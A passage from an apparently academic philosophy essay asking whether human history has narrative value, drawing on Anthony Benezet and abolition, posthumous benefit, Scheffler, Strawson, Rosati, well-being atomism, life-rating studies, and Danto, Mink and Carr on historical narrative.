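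However, achievement isn't entirely separate from narrative. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* quotes a definition from Wolf that requires a person to be "at least somewhat successfully" engaged in worthwhile projects, and later events often determine whether earlier work succeeded. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor vindicated it in the 1960s. If the evidence had instead shown that the continents were fixed, geologists might have learned just as much about the Earth with the same effort, but Wegener's work would have been a mistake instead of an early contribution to the correct theory. If the actual history is better, that is partly because a later discovery changed the significance of earlier work. It is easy to see how this is better for Wegener, but much harder to see how it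 is better apart from him.

Achievement and narrative also differ when people lose what they have gained. If humanity completed science in 2500 and forgot it all by 3000, it would still have completed it, but its history would look like a tragedy. Progress-value explains why it was good to reach the goal, but not why the later loss should affect the value of the whole history, beyond making people worse off and ignorant again.

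Narrative value would also cast doubt on Knutzen's claim that moral goals give no reason to keep humanity going. If humanity had died out in 1800, slavery would have ended too, but extinction would not have redeemed the failed slave revolts, as abolition arguably did. Counting only how many people are enslaved at each moment gives no reason to prefer abolition to extinction. But there is a reason if the end of slavery gets part of its value from the struggle against it, because people have to survive to win that struggle.

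## The view that the value lies in individual lives

Humanity might be the setting of many stories without being the protagonist of any, just as a city is the setting of many lives without having a life of its own. On this view, later events can still change the significance of earlier ones, as Velleman says they do within a single life. But they change the significance of things that particular people did, so any value that results belongs to those people. Someone who holds this view doesn't have to show that humanity can act or care, or that a history can be better without being better for anyone.

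### An abolitionist who died too early

In 1771 Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, published *Some Historical Account of Guinea*, a book about the slave trade and its "lamentable effects". He died in 1784, while the British trade was still flourishing. A year later Thomas Clarkson, a young Cambridge graduate, relied heavily on the book for a prize essay against slavery, and writing the essay made him a campaigner. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In *The History of the Abolition of the African Slave-Trade*, Clarkson called the twenty-year campaign "one of the most glorious contests" of any age.

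In two other possible histories, Benezet's life is exactly the same up to his death, but nobody reads the book. The trade continues for centuries in one, and in the other it ends in 1807 because a blight destroys the sugar plantations. The blight spares as many people from the slave ships as the ban did, but it has nothing to do with Benezet's work, much as the lottery win has nothing to do with the politician's. If his life went better in the actual history than in either of these, it did so because of a narrative relation between what he did and what happened after his death.

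Explaining that relation doesn't require a collective subject. Benezet wrote a book, Clarkson read it and campaigned, and members of Parliament voted to abolish the slave trade. Their votes made it true that Benezet had helped to end it.

### Whether anything can be good for the dead

Benezet died twenty-three years before the 1807 vote, so one may ask how it could have done him any good. O'Neill (1993), in *Future Generations*, quotes an old joke about a college fellow who was tired of doing things for posterity and "would fain see Posterity do something for us". The joke depends on the common assumption that later people can't benefit or harm earlier ones.

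In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) distinguishes two reasons for making this assumption. One is that nothing can be good or bad for people unless it affects their experience. But if a man's friends secretly despise and betray him, this seems bad for him even if he never finds out. Anyone who thinks the politician's election makes his life better without adding to the well-being in it has probably already rejected this reason.

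The other reason goes back to Epicurus and is harder to answer. The betrayed man exists when he is betrayed, but Benezet no longer existed when the ban happened.

The usual reply is that the benefit belongs to the time when the person was alive. Benezet wanted the slave trade to end, and the vote in 1807 fulfilled this desire. So he was better off in 1771, when he had the desire, than he would have been if the trade had never ended. Heathwood argues that this does not require the vote to have caused anything thirty-six years earlier. Some facts about the present depend on what happens later. Suppose Mia smokes a cigarette today and says it is her last. If she smokes another in five years, today's cigarette was not her last, though nothing has travelled back in time to change it.

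That seems to deal with the worry about timing, but it doesn't show that getting what one wanted is a benefit. Heathwood discusses an example from Richard Brandt, whose six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. If the son no longer wants to by then, staying home hardly seems bad for him. The dead no longer want anything either. One could answer that the son changed his mind and Benezet didn't. But if the son had lost the desire because of a blow to the head, the ride would still seem to do him no good.

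Fulfilled desires also can't explain why the actual history is better for Benezet than the one with the blight, since the trade ends in both, as he wanted. In the actual history, his years of work towards something worthwhile helped to bring it about. An account of posthumous benefit based on successful effort fits the example better, and it avoids Brandt's problem, because a six-year-old who wants a roller-coaster ride hasn't yet worked for anything. It still requires that success can be good for someone who never learns of it, which people who think only experiences matter won't accept.

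### What would lose its point without future people

Benezet's book could succeed only because people went on living after he died. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argues that much more of ordinary life depends on future people than anyone notices. He doesn't believe in life after death, and uses "afterlife" to mean the continued lives of other people after one's own death. Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after you died. Scheffler thinks few people would shrug this off just because they wouldn't be there to see it.

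Scheffler also thinks that many activities would seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher would have reason to lose heart, because a cure may be many decades away and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only for a short time. Political reform, new buildings and having children would lose much of their appeal for similar reasons. Yet researchers work cheerfully on problems they don't expect anyone to solve before they die, so their own deaths don't make the work seem pointless in the way that everyone else's would. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

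The asteroid may upset us so much because it would kill people we love. To remove that factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live to old age, but James describes widespread despair. People lose interest even in sex and find little pleasure in music or food. Scheffler finds it plausible that people would lose confidence in many of their activities. He suggests that when we think about a whole human life, we may be assuming it has a place in "an ongoing human history".

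He concludes that people's selfishness has limits. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and people don't treat this as a crisis, but they would regard it as a catastrophe if they learned that no more children would be born. So in some ways, the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist seems to matter more to people than their own survival and that of everyone they love.

Scheffler acknowledges that these are predictions about how people would feel, and he doesn't claim that everyone would react the same way. If he is right, individual lives depend heavily on the human future, though not always through narrative relations. The researcher needs later people to finish what she started, but a cellist who can't bear to practise in an infertile world may only need to know that people will still play the cello.

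### How long humanity has to last

Losing confidence in an activity doesn't show that it has lost its value. In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, Trisel (2004) imagines a girl who has fallen down a well and is screaming in pain. Her father, who has just learned that humanity will end in two weeks, says there is no point in helping her. The bystanders are disgusted and pull her out. Relieving her pain is worthwhile however little time is left.

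According to Trisel, people who think that extinction would make everything pointless have turned a wish for permanence into a standard of significance. Tolstoy once judged his work by whether he was improving. Later he came to think that nothing was worth doing because his deeds would one day be forgotten. His books were as good as before, but he had begun to require that they be remembered forever, which no book could achieve. Trisel adds that achievements are events, and nothing that happens later can change the fact that they occurred. If people stop treating permanence as a test of significance, it won't matter to them whether humanity lasts long. This goes further than Lenman, who thinks each generation has good reason to want successors.

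Trisel is right that what people do need not last forever to be worthwhile. Benezet also spent years teaching Black children in Philadelphia, and those lessons would have been worth giving even if the world had ended in 1785. But his book could not then have helped end the slave trade through persuasion. Trisel accepts something similar about medical researchers who will die before completing a vaccine. If nobody is going to continue their work, they may reasonably conclude that much of it was wasted.

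So a project needs humanity to last until it succeeds, and perhaps for long enough afterwards to make the success worth having. If humanity had died out in 1900, Benezet would still have helped to end the slave trade. Such projects give people a reason to care whether humanity survives the next few decades or centuries. Because each generation starts new projects, there would probably always be such a reason, but it would never become a reason to want humanity to last as long as possible.

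### Whether extinction would wrong the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that if everyone alive freely agreed to have no children, this would wrong earlier people who made sacrifices for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. So a choice that may seem to wrong nobody could be wrong even if, as some philosophers think, an act can be wrong only if it wrongs someone.

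In Kaczmarek and Beard's main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by squandering his sacrifice. They generalise that if someone goes beyond the call of duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, then failing to promote that good wrongs the person who made the sacrifice.

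In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns criticises the argument. She thinks betraying someone's trust requires an earlier agreement, and the living have made none with the dead. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will spend it on their children's education, they don't betray you by buying a new kitchen instead. She also finds it unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice.

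Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray your trust but may be justified in doing so. You trusted them to respond to moral reasons, not to obey your wishes. The distinction is useful because people have made great sacrifices for terrible causes. Confederate soldiers, for example, died to defend slavery, and nobody owes it to them to bring slavery back.

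They answer the second criticism by saying that sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile, so we don't need to say exactly when one has become worthwhile. They also accept limits on what the dead can ask. For example, a benefactor can't oblige anyone to make a greater sacrifice than the original one. This limit could matter a great deal for extinction, because raising children takes decades, and some people who didn't want any would have to give up more than many of their ancestors did.

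Even if the dead have such claims, a sacrifice can become more worthwhile without its story getting a better ending. Each additional person who benefits from a sacrifice makes it more worthwhile, without any natural limit. But Benezet's struggle against the slave trade had succeeded by the time the trade ended, and another thousand years without it wouldn't improve that ending. Kaczmarek and Beard therefore give a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend much on narrative. Knutzen doubts that debts to the past can explain why extinction would be bad, and doesn't base his own view on them.

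### A relay race that outlasts its runners

Knutzen offers another way to connect earlier people with later success. He imagines a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, so the first runners die long before anyone finishes. If their team wins, they share in the win because they were as necessary to it as the last runner. Similarly, many people share the achievement when one person sets foot on the Moon or signs a bill into law. It follows that a late runner who drops the baton can deprive the dead runners of a win.

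A race has a fixed list of runners, but it is often unclear who belonged to a team in history. Benezet was a pacifist, while the enslaved people who rose up in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 fought and killed for their freedom, and few of them can have heard of him. A defender of the individual view doesn't need to decide whether they were on his team. The defender only needs to know whether each person's actions contributed to something that person was working for, which is true of both Benezet and the rebels.

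Knutzen warns, however, that it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care mainly about one's own contribution to humanity's achievements. Someone who can do nothing to help a project may still think it important that others complete it. Trisel similarly suspects that if future people used our medicines but destroyed our art and books and pretended that we had never existed, we would no longer care how long they survived. That would mean we wanted posterity mostly for its admiration.

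If a blight had ended the slave trade in his lifetime, Benezet would presumably have been delighted. Something would be badly wrong with an abolitionist who was disappointed that people had gone free without his help. This is compatible with the individual view, which is about what makes a life go better, not what people should aim at. A friendship can enrich your life even though you would be a poor friend if that were your reason for it. But Benezet's case does mean that sharing in a win can't explain everything people hope for from the future, because some of those hopes are simply for the people who will live in it.

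### What the individual stories leave out

Some connections between historical events are not any person's success. In the ninth century, monks copied a Latin poem in which Lucretius claimed that everything consists of atoms. A book hunter rediscovered the poem in 1417, and it later influenced several founders of modern science. A historian can tell this as one story in which the copying mattered greatly. But if a monk copied the poem only because his abbot told him to, it is hard to believe that the rise of atomic physics made his life go better. If the connection has value, that value must belong to the history rather than to his life.

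The individual view also changes what there is to regret if humanity ends. For Knutzen, there would be no unfinished business to regret if humanity had already completed all its great projects. On the individual view, someone will always be halfway through something, even if it is only a garden or a degree. The end would be a shame for each of those people, but it would not be a further shame that the human story as a whole had stopped too soon. Anyone who shares Bennett's feeling will think this view leaves out the main point.

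A person's life can have a good shape without being part of any long project. Trisel doubts that people who deliver the mail or care for hospital patients need to leave a trace that lasts for thousands of years. Most people are also connected to the future through their families. Aristotle reports the belief that the fortunes of descendants can be good or bad for the dead, and a mother who goes without so that her daughter can go to school has a stake in what the daughter does.

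The victims are a harder case. Nearly two million captives died on slave ships crossing the Atlantic. Many had no part in any campaign and no chance to resist, so abolition didn't complete anything they had begun. The individual view implies that abolition improved Benezet's story but not theirs, which can seem unjust. A collective story could include them among the people whose suffering humanity eventually ended. But a captive who died in 1750 gained nothing from that ending, and it would be false comfort to say that the 1807 vote made her death less terrible.

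## The view that narrative adds no value, even to a person's life

If the 1807 vote did not improve the life of a captive who died in 1750, perhaps it did not improve Benezet's either. Several philosophers doubt that narrative makes anyone's life better, but for different reasons. Galen Strawson denies that people need to see their lives as stories. Connie Rosati suspects that talk of narrative only redescribes success. Atomists about well-being think that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. Some of these objections threaten the idea of a valuable human history more than others, and Strawson's hardly threatens it at all.

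### People who don't see their lives as stories

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Strawson distinguishes two claims and rejects both. The psychological narrativity thesis is that people ordinarily experience their lives as a story or a collection of stories. The ethical narrativity thesis is that they need to do so to live well or to be persons in the full sense. One can accept either thesis without the other. Sartre, for instance, thought that people constantly turn their lives into stories, but regretted that they do.

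Strawson's case depends on how people experience themselves over time. A diachronic person naturally thinks of the self she is now as having existed in the distant past and as continuing into the distant future. An episodic person doesn't, though she knows she has been the same human being throughout. Henry James described one of his early books as "the work of quite another person than myself", though he remembered writing it. Strawson counts himself as episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up at him, but has no sense that this happened to the self who is now remembering it.

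Diachronic people may find such a life chilling, or doubt that anyone who lives it can be loyal. Strawson answers with Montaigne, who complained that he had hardly a trace of memory but thought friendship was what he did best. Strawson thinks a gift for friendship shows in how someone behaves now, not in how well he recalls old times. The past still shapes an episodic person, as hours of practice shape a musician's playing long after she has forgotten them. Strawson also thinks that narrating one's own life usually does harm, because people smooth and alter the past whenever they retell it.

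A single flourishing episodic life is enough to refute the claim that nobody can live well without a story, but not to refute Velleman or Kauppinen, because neither of them requires people to tell their own stories. If an episodic politician wins office after years of effort, Kauppinen can say that her success makes her life better even if she feels no connection to the person who made the effort.

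Strawson does damage one of Velleman's arguments, though. Velleman thinks the perspective of a whole life has an authority that the financial perspective lacks, because people can't help occupying it. Strawson says he has no interest in what he has made of his life. If that is true, the perspective is optional for at least some people. Velleman could reply that Strawson still has the bare capacity to care about his life as a whole. But then it is harder to see why a perspective he never takes should determine what is good for him.

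People can also easily make too much of the fact that a life can be narrated. Strawson points out that even dogs and horses can be the subjects of excellent biographies. Lamarque (2004), in *On not expecting too much from narrative*, argues that very little is required for something to be a narrative, and that many of the more striking claims about narrative are either poorly supported or apply only to special kinds, usually literary or fictional. These special kinds are a misleading model for other narratives. A novelist may include an early failure so that a later success can redeem it, but nobody arranged the politician's failures for that purpose.

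### Two replies to Strawson

In *Can Narratoscepticism Be a Valid Alternative?*, Lukić (2024) objects that Strawson's evidence consists of himself and some dead writers. He suspects that people become episodic because of trauma, or because they live in a consumer society where only the present counts. He also argues that we needn't rewrite the theory of the self to accommodate episodic people, just as moral philosophers don't rewrite ethics to accommodate psychopaths, who make up less than one per cent of the population.

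The evidence is too thin to show how common episodic people are. But comparing them to psychopaths assumes what Lukić needs to show. Psychopaths fail to meet the demands of ordinary morality, so they are no counterexample to it, whereas Montaigne seems to have been a good friend. Lukić also argues that people must see themselves as characters in a social story to understand what others expect of them. But a nurse can surely know what her patients expect without thinking of her career as a story. Lukić admits that the ethical thesis, which is the one that concerns value, still needs an argument.

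A different reply draws on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur. Arca (2018), in *Opaque Selves*, points out that Strawson relies on introspection, and that other people introspect and find a lasting self. Ricoeur denied that anyone has direct access to the self. On his view, people come to understand themselves by interpreting the symbols and stories of their culture, so narrative is primarily something a culture provides rather than a mental habit that some people have and others lack. He also stressed that others can count on someone who keeps a promise because she holds to it even if her wishes have changed.

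This is a good reason to doubt Strawson's claim that his present self literally wasn't in the boat, but his ethical claim doesn't depend on it. An episodic woman can keep a promise because she knows that she made it and that someone is relying on her today. She may have learned what promises are from her culture's stories, but it doesn't follow that she must treat her own life as a story.

### A species without a story of its own

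If people can live well without telling themselves a story about their lives, humanity's lack of a story about itself is no defect. Much of what the past gives the present doesn't depend on anyone remembering it, just as practice improves a musician's playing whether or not she recalls the practice sessions. Most farmers sow wheat without thinking about the people who domesticated it some ten thousand years ago, and most schoolchildren write zero without thinking about the Indian mathematicians who developed it. Human history could go well even if people never agreed on whether it is a story of progress or decline.

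Strawson removes a requirement that humanity couldn't meet, but he doesn't show that humanity is the kind of subject that Velleman and Kauppinen ask for. An episodic person is still one person, with a mind and a present life that can flourish.

Forgetting may also be worse for humanity than it was for Montaigne. He thought his poor memory had the advantage that he remembered fewer insults, and if he forgot a debt, his creditor could remind him. If humanity forgot the crimes that Margalit wants it to remember, nobody outside humanity could remind it. People may therefore have a moral duty to remember atrocities even if telling one's own story makes no life better.

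### Whether success explains everything

Rosati's objection in *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) goes deeper because it concerns the events of a life rather than how anyone thinks about them. She finds it plausible that the value of a life depends partly on how its parts are related, and she allows that later events can change the significance of earlier ones. But she doubts that these narrative relations contribute anything that other theories of well-being have left out.

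Rosati's main example is a pianist whose success can be said to give meaning to her earlier years of study, since it shows that they paid off. Many theories already count it as good for her that she achieved something worthwhile through long effort, and Rosati thinks narrative adds nothing to this. She makes the same point about John Rawls's view that a good life consists in carrying out a rational plan. A doctor with a thriving practice has carried out her plan, and saying that her training now "means" something more is just another way to report this.

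The objection works well against Velleman's cases. The politician who wins the election has achieved what he worked for, while the one who wins the lottery hasn't. The troubled marriage looks harder because Velleman designed each ending to fulfil one desire and frustrate another. But the couple worked at their marriage for ten years and never acted on the wish to start afresh, so only the ending in which the marriage succeeds is an achievement. Anyone who values achievement can prefer that ending without appealing to narrative.

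Harman's example of the two gay men is harder to explain without narrative. Neither man does anything to bring about the change he lives through, so achievement can't explain why moving from exclusion to acceptance seems better than the reverse. Perhaps narrative can, but a simpler explanation may be that losing acceptance is especially painful. Readers may not manage to set that pain aside, even when told that the two men fare equally well in total.

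Rosati still thinks that life stories can be useful. In her view, something is good for a person when it suits them, which typically means that it supports their sense of their own worth, enlivens them, and gives them direction and motivation. She suggests that telling one's life story can help create this relation to oneself as "author/protagonist". For example, a woman whose restaurant has failed after five years can truthfully describe those years as a waste of money or as the time when she learned to run a business, and the second description may help her try again. Rosati thinks that such stories matter most after failures, because successful people hardly need them.

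A reader who commented on the essay objected that the proper response to bad circumstances is to change them, citing victims of domestic abuse who come to believe that they want or deserve it. Rosati means faithful stories, which excludes some of these cases. Even so, a faithful story would be good for the restaurant owner because of its effects on her, much like a good night's sleep. Rosati's suggestion doesn't give the relation between the failure and a later success any value of its own.

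Applied to history, the redundancy objection still allows collective achievements to be valuable. Knutzen can still say that completing science would be good, since he values progress towards a worthwhile goal, and the people who ended smallpox still did something magnificent together. But the objection implies that a later success can't redeem an earlier effort that didn't contribute to it. Samuel Sharpe led a revolt in Jamaica in 1831 that colonial forces crushed, but news of it and of the reprisals helped to persuade Parliament to abolish slavery in 1833. Someone who values only achievement can therefore count the revolt as part of a success. They can't say the same of a revolt on a slave ship that left no survivors and no record, even if it seems fitting that abolition should redeem that revolt too.

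Stories about humanity could still be useful in the way Rosati describes. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now slowly recovering. Knowing this may encourage someone who has despaired of climate treaties. The benefit goes to her and the people she helps, and it doesn't require humanity to have an interest in the shape of its history.

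### Putting the value back into the moments

An atomist about well-being accepts none of Velleman's departures from addition. According to Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, atomists hold that well-being at a moment is more basic than well-being over a life, that nothing that happens at other times affects well-being at that moment, and that the order of the moments makes no difference when one combines them. The best-known atomists, Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, are hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good for people in itself.

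Hedonism has trouble with examples like a Nobel Prize. A laureate may feel numb when the call comes and seldom think about the prize afterwards, but it still seems to make her life go much better. Hersch and Weltman (2022), in *A new well-being atomism*, try to account for this while still treating a life's well-being as the sum of the well-being at each moment. They divide well-being at a moment into what the person enjoys then, the value her situation has in light of her past, and the value it has in light of what she expects or could expect. Each moment after the award is better for the laureate because her past contains the work that makes the award valuable, whether or not she looks back on it.

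On this view, Velleman's two lives do not have equal totals. Success after a hard childhood is worth more than the same success after an easy one, so the rising life might run 2, 4, 7, 10 and total 23, while the falling life still totals 20. Likewise, the politician's years in office score higher than his years as a lottery winner would. People are right to prefer the rising life or the election, but Hersch and Weltman say they are responding to better moments rather than to narrative.

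These better moments are probably not self-contained. Hersch and Weltman imagine an actor, Val, who toils in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and wins an Academy Award in 2005. They say the award is more valuable because of a fact about the present, namely that Val is now someone who has toiled. Suppose another winner, Sal, had steady work all along but falsely remembers years of obscurity. If Sal's award is worth as much as Val's, the real toil didn't matter. If it is worth less, the difference seems to lie in what happened before 2005. One can describe Val's past in the present tense, but one could equally say that Benezet was, in 1771, someone whose book would help end the slave trade. Hersch and Weltman don't allow the actual future to count in that way.

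They discuss a physicist, Albert, who dies a year before finishing his life's research. His student Joan completes it for his sake, using the methods he taught her. They hold that this benefits Albert only to the extent that he expected it, or could have expected it, while alive. If a freak accident had stopped Joan, Albert's life would have been just as good, which they accept as a drawback of their view. When they discuss an athlete's training, they compare effort to an investment, whose value depends on reasonable expectations, not luck. The comparison explains why it would be unfair to sack a banker whose careful choices turn out badly. But those choices still leave the client poorer, whereas Albert has no later moment at which he could suffer the loss.

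By the same reasoning, Benezet did not benefit from the 1807 vote. He could reasonably have expected the same things while alive whatever happened after his death, so his life would have been just as good if nobody had ever read his book.

Atomists also have less reason to favour a rising history than a rising life. A person who succeeds after a hard childhood can look back on it, but someone born in the last century of a rising history may have been comfortable from the start, and the hardship of the first century happened to other people. So the atomist explanation for favouring Velleman's rising life doesn't apply to a rising history. If people fare equally well in total, atomism implies that a history of improvement is no better for them than a history of decline, and that we can assess only how well each person's life went.

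### How people rate imaginary lives

Atomists also have to explain why so many people seem to care how a life ends, a tendency psychologists have confirmed. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), by Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi, reports three studies in which participants judged how desirable various lives were. In one of the stories, which Daniel Kahneman describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a woman called Jen is extremely happy until she dies painlessly in a car accident, at 30 in one version and at 60 in another. In further versions she lives five more years, which are pleasant but less so than before.

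Participants rated the wonderful life as better if it ended abruptly than if it continued with mildly pleasant years. Diener and his colleagues call this the James Dean effect, after the actor who died at 24. They also found that participants rated terrible lives as more desirable with some moderately bad years added at the end, and named this effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who survived the Soviet labour camps. Participants paid little attention to how long a life lasted.

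These results show that people don't judge lives by adding up good and bad years, but people could be mistaken in this. Bradley thinks that James Dean's early death makes a better story and that this misleads people about what was good for him. The neglect of duration supports his suspicion, since it is hard to believe that thirty extra years of great happiness don't benefit someone. The studies also test endings more than narrative relations, since Jen's last five years neither redeem her earlier life nor spoil anything she was working for.

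Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, come closer to testing narrative. They asked 68 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 18 short life stories from 0 to 100. In one story, Alex discovers a drug at 35 and enjoys the world's praise until he dies at 75. In another version, people learn after his death that the drug causes serious birth defects. In a third story, Jose is a political activist who dies after forty years in prison, and in its second version his country later honours him as a hero. Each student rated both versions of each life:

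| Life | Rating | Story ends at death | Reversal after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | How good the life is | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Alex | How much happiness it contains | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Jose | How good the life is | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| Jose | How much happiness it contains | 30.0 | 38.8 |

The goodness ratings are what Kauppinen would expect, and they count against the idea that most people find posthumous benefit absurd. But the happiness ratings are puzzling, because nothing people learned after Alex died could have made him less happy while he lived. Rozin and Stellar suggest that the new ending may affect how the students see the whole life, or that the students may find it hard to ignore something Alex never knew. If either mistake affected the happiness ratings, it may have affected the goodness ratings too.

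A second experiment bears on Bradley's explanation. Rozin and Stellar asked 38 other students how engaging each story would be as a book or film. Across the stories, their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the first group's ratings of how good the lives were. Jose's vindication after death was the most engaging story, but the first group had rated his life second worst. The least engaging story, about a man who works hard, raises two children and goes fly-fishing, described the life they had rated second best. When Rozin and Stellar compared only stories with similar endings, they found a moderate correlation that wasn't statistically significant. So an interest in good stories probably doesn't explain the main result. These findings also fit Velleman's distinction between a better life and a more enjoyable tale, and suggest that ordinary people can draw it.

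All these participants were judging individuals. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people about the whole human future, and found that many more judged extinction uniquely bad if they were told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. But that experiment concerned how good the future would be, not the order of events or how they were connected.

A better test would describe two histories with equal total well-being, one improving and one declining, and vary whether earlier people's efforts caused the improvement. Even a clear preference would need careful interpretation. If participants showed the James Dean effect, they would say humanity should end at its height rather than continue for a thousand mildly pleasant years. Jen's extra years go to someone who has already had a wonderful life, but those thousand years would contain the entire lives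 of billions of people.

### Narrative value for histories but not for people

Someone could accept every objection to narrative value in a person's life and still believe that history can have it. Raibley distinguishes well-being from the kind of value that a benevolent God would consider when choosing which world to create. G. E. Moore was mainly concerned with this second kind. Franz Brentano similarly held that it is better for things to go from bad to good than from good to bad. Neither view implies that anyone's life goes better.

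Hersch and Weltman do not rule out this combination. They think some of the regret people feel about Albert's unfinished research may be about the research itself, and they allow that the world may contain less value if the research is never finished. Someone could therefore be an atomist about Albert's welfare and also a Moorean about the history of physics.

The combination is consistent, but it has lost most of its support, since Velleman's examples all concern what is good for a person. Brentano's principle is also hard to believe when applied to every kind of improvement. Raibley reports an objection from Dale Dorsey, who imagines a life that contains nothing but pleasures produced by a machine. It isn't clear that such a life is worse if it declines than if it improves. The same seems true of a history in which people's welfare depends only on the weather. If the climate slowly becomes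 milder in one world and harsher in another, and total welfare is the same in both, it is hard to care which world exists.

If people bring about the improvement by learning to irrigate fields and prevent disease, the rising history looks better. But Rosati's objection then applies again, because people in that history may simply have achieved more. A defender of narrative value needs a pair of histories that match in both welfare and achievement. Suppose a people suffers centuries of famine, and its descendants breed a crop that ends famine everywhere. In the other history, the same famines occur, but a distant people who have never gone hungry breed the same crop with equal effort and equal benefit. Anyone who thinks the first history is even slightly better has found something that neither welfare nor achievement explains.

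## Whether the human story is found in events or made by its tellers

A history might tell of a people who suffer famine and whose descendants end famine everywhere by breeding a new crop. Its shape is satisfying partly because the account stops there. If it continued for another five centuries, in which the crop slowly ruined the soil, the breeders might seem only to have postponed a disaster. Someone has to decide where a story begins and ends and what it includes. If human history gets its shape from such decisions, we may learn more from that shape about the storytellers than about how well history has gone.

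### What nobody could know at the time

In 1618 a group of Protestant noblemen threw three Catholic officials out of a window of Prague Castle. Historians now say that this started the Thirty Years War, but nobody could have said so then, without knowing that the fighting would last until 1648. The philosopher Arthur Danto called descriptions that refer to a later event in this way narrative sentences. *What did Danto show?* explains the idea through Danto's Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything the moment it happens and writes it down at once. The Chronicler would record the fall from the window in 1618 but could not describe it as the start of a thirty-year war.

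To report a narrative relation, people need sentences that describe an event by its relation to later ones. An ideal chronicle, which records everything perfectly as it happens, would include Benezet's publication of a book in 1771, but not that the book would help to end the British slave trade. It would therefore leave out everything that narrative value is supposed to depend on.

Danto argued that a complete description of an event would have to place it in all the right stories, which nobody can do without knowing the future. He concluded that arranging events into stories involves "an element of sheer arbitrariness". He also used the point against anyone who, like Hegel, claims to know the plot of history as a whole. According to *Danto's Dialectic*, he tried to show that such a claim violates the conditions that make historical knowledge possible. It would require telling the story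 of the present from the standpoint of a future that hasn't happened.

*What did Danto show?* replies that much of this is true of biology too. When a population of animals splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun until many generations later, but biologists don't conclude that species are arbitrary. If the future was still open in 1618, the claim that a thirty-year war had begun was neither true nor false that year, but it is true now. Sometimes the facts are already there and people lack the concept they need to recognize them. In 1831 Darwin searched a Welsh valley for fossils and missed the marks that glaciers had left all around him.

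That seems a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness. Descriptions that depend on the future are provisional, and a historian who waits can get them right. But the reply is awkward for humanity, because if human history isn't over, there may not yet be an answer to whether it is a success.

### Mink and White on where plots come from

The philosopher Louis Mink thought that waiting would not be enough. "Stories are not lived but told," he wrote in 1970. In a 1978 essay, translated into Portuguese as *Forma Narrativa como um Instrumento Cognitivo*, Mink (2024) argues that people still unknowingly assume the past is already a story before any historian tells it. He traces this assumption to the idea of universal history, which holds that all human events belong to a single story with a single theme. In May 1789, less than two months before the French Revolution began, the poet Friedrich Schiller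 told students at Jena that universal history explained how Europe had arrived at a stable peace. Few people now expect anyone to write the universal story, but Mink thinks they still assume it exists.

If the human story were found in events, true histories of its parts should join into a longer history. Mink argues that they don't, because when one narrative is added to another, the end of the first is no longer an end. If someone combined Sophocles's *Oedipus Rex* and *Antigone* into one play, each would become an act. In the same way, the fall of Rome can end a history of Rome and begin a history of medieval Europe. Anyone who combined the histories of all peoples into a history of humanity would have to give the whole a new shape.

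Mink also thinks evidence can't confirm the shape. Evidence can settle whether a battle took place and whether it caused a famine, but there is no accepted procedure for showing that a historian has combined such facts in the right way. The facts also don't come already divided into events. The French Revolution may be one event in a history of Europe and thousands of events in a history of Paris. Mink accepts that individual statements about the past are true or false, but he thinks the past's significance depends on the disciplined imagination of those who write about it.

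The historian Hayden White went further and argued that historians give a bare chronicle of events one of the plots their culture offers, such as romance, comedy, tragedy or satire. A historian of the Soviet Union could treat 1917 as the hopeful opening of a romance or the first act of a tragedy. Elgabsi and Gilbert (2020), in *On Some Moral Implications of Linguistic Narrativism Theory*, quote White's view that plots are not "in the nature of propositions" that people can test as they test facts. If so, someone who thinks that abolition redeemed the failed slave revolts has chosen a plot rather than discovered something about the revolts.

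### Carr's reply

David Carr, who holds that a plural subject lasts only while its members say "we", thinks that Mink and White misdescribe ordinary life. *La narrativa y el mundo real*, a Spanish translation of a 1986 essay by Carr, argues that events already have a narrative form before anyone writes about them. Carr writes that narrative is not just a way to describe events, because "its structure inheres in the events themselves".

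The physical world may be only a sequence of events, but histories are about people, and people don't experience their lives that way. In an example Carr takes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, someone listening to a melody hears each note in relation to the notes just past and the notes she expects. Action has even more structure. A baker mixes dough, lets it rise and bakes it, all to make a loaf. Her work has a beginning, a middle and an end, whether or not she tells anyone about it.

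One objection is that a storyteller knows how things turned out and can leave out whatever proved irrelevant, while the baker doesn't yet know whether the loaf will burn. Carr concedes that people who act can only imagine having hindsight. But he thinks acting consists largely in looking back on the present from an expected future, and changing course when that future looks different. People also tell stories in the middle of what they are doing. If you ask a woman why there is a hole in her kitchen wall, she will probably explain what was wrong with the pipes and what she plans to do next.

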